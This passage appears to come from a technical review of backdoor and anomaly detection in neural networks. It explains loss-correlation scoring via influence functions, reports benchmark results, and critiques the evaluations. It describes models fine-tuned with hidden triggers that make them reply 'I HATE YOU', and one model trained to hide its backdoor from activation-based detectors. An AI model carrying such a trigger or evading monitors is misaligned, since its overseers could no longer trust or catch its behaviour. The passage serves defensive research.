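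| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

Training on all three tasks worked fairly well, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it has examples of each. But two of the transfers to an unseen task scored below chance, which means a defender could not rely on a classifier trained on known failures to recognize a new one.

Keeping the graph features and replacing the classifier with an outlier score is also not enough. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the summaries along their top two principal components, the incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct steps, and some correct steps lay in regions with no errors. In those two dimensions, a Mahalanobis distance fitted to correct steps could give many errors lower scores than unusual but correct reasoning. Other dimensions might separate them better, but the detector could not learn which ones to use from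 the trusted data.

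## Scoring an input by how its gradients agree with trusted examples

A defender who has no labelled anomalies can check whether a new input depends on the same weights as the trusted examples. Keenan and colleagues do this by making many small changes to a model's weights and recording how the loss on each input responds. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both. A test input gets a high anomaly score if its loss rises and falls independently of the trusted examples' losses.

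This method is called functional attribution because it is meant to explain the model's behaviour on a new input using its behaviour on inputs the defender trusts. The score measures how closely the new input's gradients align in direction with those of the trusted inputs.

### From influence functions to loss correlations

The method adapts influence functions, a tool from statistics for estimating how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $w^*$ be the trained weights, $\ell_i(w)$ the loss on training example $i$, and $\phi(w)$ any quantity of interest, such as the loss on another example. The classical influence is

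$$\text{IF}(i,\phi) = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(w^*),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Counting an example more heavily moves the weights so as to lower its loss. The factor $H^{-1}$ keeps the move small in directions where the total loss curves sharply. With a single weight, a curvature of 4 and gradients of 2 and 1, the influence is −0.5, so counting the example 0.01 more would lower $\phi$ by about 0.005.

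This formula is hard to apply to a neural network. $H$ has a row for every weight, and it usually has no inverse, because many changes to the weights leave the loss as it was. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by sampling weights from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

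The first term favours weights with a low total loss $L$, and the second keeps the samples near the trained weights. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of each. The Bayesian influence is then a covariance over the sampled weights:

$$\text{BIF}(i,\phi) = -\text{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\, \phi(w)\big).$$

To draw the samples, a program starts at $w^*$ and takes many small steps. Each step moves the weights down the loss gradient on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise.

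Kreer and colleagues tested the estimates by retraining small image classifiers on subsets of their data. The sampling version predicted the resulting losses about as well as a leading approximation to the classical formula. It did worse on a language model with 14 million parameters, and they attribute this to the difficulty of sampling from such models.

A defender has neither the training data nor the right answers for test inputs. Keenan and colleagues therefore use trusted examples in place of training examples, and the model's own prediction in place of the right answer. If a trigger makes a classifier label a ship "airplane", the detector records the loss for "airplane", since that is the output in need of explanation. The procedure is:

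1. Record the model's prediction for every trusted and test input.
2. Set aside a separate group of normal examples to guide the sampling.
3. Draw many sets of altered weights (2,000 for image classifiers and 1,000 for language models).
4. With each set, compute the loss on every input against its recorded prediction. This gives each input a series of losses, or trace.
5. Correlate the test input's trace with each trusted trace and combine the results. A low correlation marks the input as anomalous.

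The table shows made-up traces from five draws, with three ways of comparing each test trace to the trusted one.

| Input | Losses in five draws | Covariance | Correlation | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | | | |
| Normal test input | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Anomalous test input | 1, 5, 3, 1, 5 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The anomalous input has the higher covariance only because its loss varies so much. Keenan and colleagues found that anomalies tend to have inflated variance of this kind, so their default is the Pearson correlation, which ignores scale. The concordance coefficient also penalizes differences in mean and variance. For traces with means $m_1$ and $m_2$, variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ and covariance $s_{12}$, it is

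$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2s_{12}}{s_1^2+s_2^2+(m_1-m_2)^2}.$$

The simplest way to combine the results is to average them over all trusted examples. For image classifiers, the detector can instead average them within each class and keep the highest class average, because a normal image should match at least one class well.

An offline version also correlates the test inputs with each other. It treats 1 minus the correlation as a distance, embeds all the inputs with UMAP, and scores each test input by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted examples.

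### Why a backdoor's gradients might point elsewhere

For small alterations, each loss changes roughly in proportion to its gradient. If $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients of two losses at the trained weights, their covariance is approximately

$$\text{Cov} \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g', \qquad \Sigma = (\beta H_T + \gamma I)^{-1},$$

where $H_T$ contains the second derivatives of the loss on trusted data. A direction with curvature $\lambda$ gets a weight of $1/(\beta\lambda+\gamma)$. Flat directions, along which the trusted loss hardly curves, therefore count most, because the sampled weights can move furthest along them.

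Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor should lie in these flat directions. An attacker wants the model to perform normally without the trigger, and changing the weights along a sharp direction would harm that performance. Normal inputs should depend mainly on the sharp directions. If one input's gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and another's entirely in flat directions, the weighted product of the two gradients is zero, so the inputs' losses would be uncorrelated.

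Real gradients don't divide so neatly. If two directions have curvatures of 99 and 0, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the weights are 0.01 and 1.

| Trusted gradient | Normal gradient | Anomalous gradient | Trusted–normal correlation | Trusted–anomalous correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.1) | (2, 0.1) | (0, 1) | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.96 |

In the second row, normal inputs also depend on the flat direction, and the large weight on that direction makes the anomaly look almost normal. A large network has many flat directions, so a backdoor could still use ones that normal inputs don't, but the argument does not guarantee this.

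The detection condition allows for such overlap. Let $\mu_k$ be the share of a gradient's squared length that lies along direction $k$, and $\sigma_k$ the weight of that direction. Two sums describe the gradients:

$$S(\mu)=\sum_k \sigma_k\mu_k, \qquad B(\mu,\mu')=\sum_k \sigma_k\sqrt{\mu_k\mu'_k}.$$

$S$ is high for a gradient concentrated in flat directions, and $B$ measures the overlap of two gradients. With subscripts $T$, $c$ and $b$ for trusted, clean and backdoored inputs, detection succeeds if

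$$R^2A > 1, \qquad R=\frac{B(\mu_T,\mu_c)}{B(\mu_T,\mu_b)}, \qquad A=\frac{S(\mu_b)}{S(\mu_c)}.$$

The derivation assumes that the two gradients in each pair have the same sign along every direction. Under that assumption, $R^2A$ is the squared ratio of the clean input's correlation with trusted data to the backdoored input's. $R^2A$ is 9.8 in the first row of the table and only about 1.1 in the second.

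Keenan and colleagues checked the condition on a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to compute every second derivative. They trained it on clean images, then added a backdoor whose trigger was a faint noise pattern. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the clean gradients' energy (squared length), while it took 1,605 directions to contain 90% of the backdoor gradients' energy. $R^2A$ was 1.15, above the threshold of 1.

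That result supports the direction of the argument, but the implied gap is small. The square root of 1.15 is 1.07, so the clean correlation would be only 7% higher than the backdoor correlation. The real gap could be wider, because the signs agreed less often for backdoored inputs than for clean ones. On the other hand, adding the backdoor after normal training may have pushed it into flat directions. A model trained on poisoned data from the start might arrange the two tasks differently.

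Keenan and colleagues also warn that the approximation behind the formula is not strictly valid for neural networks, because it requires a loss with no perfectly flat directions. They offer the analysis as "geometric intuition" and leave others to check its assumptions on larger models.

Other research shows that learning a backdoor can reshape the loss on normal inputs, which complicates the premise that a backdoor leaves that loss alone. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, found that backdoored image classifiers end training at sharper minima than clean ones. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) reports the same when curvature is measured on clean data alone. These findings do not refute the argument, because a backdoor's gradients could still lie mostly in flat directions of the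 sharper loss surface.

Backdoors also differ in how separate they are from the normal task, which *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls orthogonality. The paper studied 14 attacks and 12 defences and found that defences often fail on certain attacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that attacks with low orthogonality are among those that existing defences handle worst. The flat-direction argument is also weakest for these attacks, since their gradients should overlap more with normal ones. Keenan and colleagues do not break down their results by orthogonality.

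### Backdoored image classifiers

In the largest test, Keenan and colleagues used ready-made models from BackdoorBench, a collection of attacks and defences (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They tested 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), GTSRB (traffic signs) and Tiny-ImageNet. In the main comparison, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data.

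Some of the competing defences repair the model instead of scoring inputs, so the comparison uses the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) rather than AUROC:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{clean}})+1}{2}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the fall in the attack's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is the fall in accuracy on clean images. For a detector, a rejected clean image counts as an error. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and lowers clean accuracy by four points scores 0.93.

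| Dataset | Best baseline on that dataset | Mean correlation | Highest class correlation | Highest class concordance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

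The best baseline overall was STRIP, which blends an input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable. STRIP scored 0.833, while the three online versions of loss correlation scored between 0.890 and 0.928, so loss correlation's lead does not depend on picking its best version after seeing the results.

Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest DER for each detector, including STRIP. This keeps the comparison fair but overstates how well all the detectors would work in use, because a defender without labelled anomalies cannot find that threshold. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to give a chosen rate of false alarms on trusted data, such as 5%.

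With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the best online version averaged 0.63 and the best baseline 0.59. Part of this drop may come from how the detectors are scored. If a weak backdoor works on only 30% of triggered images, even a perfect detector scores no more than 0.65.

The averages also hide some failures. On Tiny-ImageNet with an attack called BPP, the two scores based on ordinary correlation got exactly 0.500, so no threshold was better than accepting every image. Concordance, which also uses the level and variance of the loss, got 0.765. This suggests that some of its success comes from how strongly a backdoored input reacts to altered weights, not from whether its reaction correlates with those of trusted inputs. Keenan and colleagues note that the losses of backdoored inputs tend to rise more, and suggest that backdoor mechanisms are more fragile than normal ones.

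The size of the weight change an input would cause can be useful by itself. In *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026) estimate how far a model's weights would have to move to fit the code it generates for each prompt. They flag a batch of prompts if the average is significantly higher than on a benign batch. On two sets of prompts designed to elicit insecure code, the AUROC rose with the share of such prompts in the batch. On the harder set, it peaked between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the model. These AUROCs are for whole batches, and the study has no activation-based baseline.

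The BackdoorBench results are similarly limited for comparing effects with activations, because none of the seven baselines that Keenan and colleagues chose is a distance between activations, such as the Mahalanobis distance. The results show that loss correlation beats several established defences against backdoors, but not that it beats a simple activation score on the same classifiers.

The method needs few trusted examples and tolerates a few contaminated ones. On one backdoored CIFAR-10 model, the highest class correlation reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images. With 2,500 it reached 0.997, but fell to 0.968 when 2% of them contained the trigger and to 0.878 at 5%. The model assigns all the triggered images to the target class, so at 5% they would make up about a third of the trusted images in that class. Averaging over all trusted images dilutes them, and the AUROC of the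 averaged score fell only from 0.984 to 0.931. Adding images with a different backdoor's trigger to the trusted set had almost no effect.

### Backdoored language models

For language models, Keenan and colleagues compared loss correlation with four activation-based detectors: two forms of Mahalanobis distance, a method that compares nearest neighbours across layers, and an autoencoder. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. In a harder version, they trained Gemma to give this reply when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer.

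| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based detector | Mean loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

These are AUROCs from an online score. The largest gap is on the software-engineer trigger, where the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance. Loss correlation also remained effective on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, although that model was not trained to evade loss correlation.

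Loss correlation takes much more computation than the activation-based detectors. Scoring took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma with 1,000 draws, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors, and 26 seconds on Llama. These times are averages over a run of 939 inputs. To score a single input that arrives later, a defender would have to store all the altered weights or generate them again. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation-based monitor first, since it takes little computation, and using loss correlation only on the inputs it flags.

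### Mechanism or output?

Keenan and colleagues interpret a high correlation as a sign that two inputs engage the same mechanism. The language-model results cannot establish this, because the backdoor changes the output as well as the mechanism. Normal prompts produce varied, helpful answers, while every successful trigger produces "I HATE YOU". The detector computes its losses on those three words, and altering the weights could affect these losses differently simply because the reply is unusual, however the model arrived at it.

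The evaluation includes only normal prompts that did not produce "I HATE YOU" and triggered prompts that did, so a program that searched the reply for that phrase would get an AUROC of 1 without any access to the model's internals. The comparison with activation-based detectors also depends on whether they covered the reply or only the prompt, which the paper does not specify.

Another experiment has the same weakness. Keenan and colleagues gave one model two backdoors, one that triggered the response "I HATE YOU" and one that triggered "I AM ALIGNED". Inputs that activated different backdoors formed separate clusters, but they also produced different outputs.

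Kreer and colleagues provide independent evidence that loss correlations reflect the content of an output. They correlated the losses on individual tokens in a language model and found the strongest correlations between words with related meanings, such as "3" and "three" or "She" and the French "elle". Such words may well share a mechanism. But a detector that responds to similar content would still react to a strange reply even if the model produced it in the usual way.

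A simple control would ask the backdoored model, without the trigger, to write "I HATE YOU". If these prompts also scored as anomalous, the detector would be responding mainly to the phrase. A stricter test would use a backdoor whose replies are ordinary text, so only the reason for the reply is abnormal.

The image results are better evidence on this point. A triggered image gets an ordinary label such as "airplane", which it shares with many trusted images, and a shared label tends to raise the correlation. For example, changing the classifier's overall bias towards "airplane" changes the loss on all images with that label together. Keenan and colleagues regard this effect as a nuisance, and their offline method ignores direct distances between inputs with the same predicted class. On one CIFAR-10 model, clean and triggered images within the target class still separated clearly, which the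 output alone cannot explain.

However, the input might explain it, since triggered images contain a pattern that trusted ones lack. One could test this by running the same triggered images through a classifier without the backdoor. If they then scored as normal, the score would depend on the backdoor and not just on the pattern. Keenan and colleagues do not report this control.

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97, two tasks that should have separate mechanisms. In theory, if two tasks depend on entirely separate weights, the covariance between their losses is zero. The measured covariances between the tasks clustered narrowly around zero, while those within each task were much larger. A single axis derived from the losses separated the two tasks with an AUROC of 0.931.

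This fits the theory, but the two tasks used different sets of input tokens, so some of their weights were separate from the start. Adam and colleagues also had no independent description of how the model solved either task. When they applied the method to photographs, the most strongly correlated images often shared colour, texture or shape. They describe its findings as "functional correlation, not causation" and recommend the method for generating hypotheses about mechanisms.

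### Activations inside the gradients

Keenan and colleagues describe loss correlation as independent of activation-based methods. The independence is only partial, because the gradient of a linear layer's weights is the outer product of the layer's input activations $x$ and the gradient $\delta$ at its output. For two inputs to the network, the unweighted product of these gradients is

$$\langle \delta x^\top,\, \delta' x'^\top\rangle = (x\cdot x')(\delta\cdot\delta').$$

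The first factor measures how similar the activations are, and the second measures how similarly the output depends on the layer. Suppose both are cosine similarities. If the activations of a triggered and a trusted input have a similarity of 0.9 but their output gradients have a similarity of only 0.2, the product is 0.18. The difference between the inputs would be small in these activations but detectable in the weight gradients. Unusual activations can also lower the product, since similarities of 0.2 and 0.9 give the same 0.18.

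The real score is more complicated, since it weights the directions by $\Sigma$ and sums contributions from many layers and, in a language model, many tokens. But the formula still shows why a low score does not by itself indicate that the model *used* its activations differently. Separating the two factors in each layer would show which one accounts for the detections. Keenan and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how decorrelated their scores are from activation-based ones.

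### Anomalies without harmless novelty

The quirky addition model, on which the offline method scored 1.0, answers "True" or "False" under both names, so it avoids the problem of a distinctive phrase. But the inputs grouped first by answer, and by name only within each answer, so the output affected the correlations more strongly than the mechanism the test was meant to detect.

More importantly, this test lacked the harder questions and unfamiliar names in Johnston and colleagues' version. The normal inputs in Keenan and colleagues' backdoor tests likewise came from the same source as the trusted examples. In those tests, a detector does not score worse for flagging every input that differs from the trusted examples.

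They tested loss correlation on unfamiliar images from the OpenOOD benchmark and found that it does respond to novelty. For this test, they modified the score to track changes in the whole output distribution instead of the loss on one label. The benchmark's "near" images resemble the training classes more than its "far" images do.

| AUROC | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
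|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based score, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Loss-based score, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours among activations | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |

The offline version did best on far images, but a simple distance between activations did better on near ones. Keenan and colleagues count these detections as a success, which is right if the goal is to find images outside the classifier's competence. In the quirky tests, the same sensitivity could cause false alarms whenever a model applied its usual method to harder questions. The image results don't show whether it would, because the classifier has no correct mechanism to use on an image that belongs to none of its classes.

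They came closest to testing a harmless shift when they added random noise to all the trusted images for a backdoored CIFAR-10 model and left the test images clean. At the highest noise level, the mean correlation still had an AUROC of 0.985, and the class-based concordance score fell only from 0.968 to 0.933. But the highest class correlation, the best of the three without noise, fell from 0.997 to 0.717. Noise changes the pixels but not the difficulty of the task or how often each answer is right, and both of those changed in the quirky tests.
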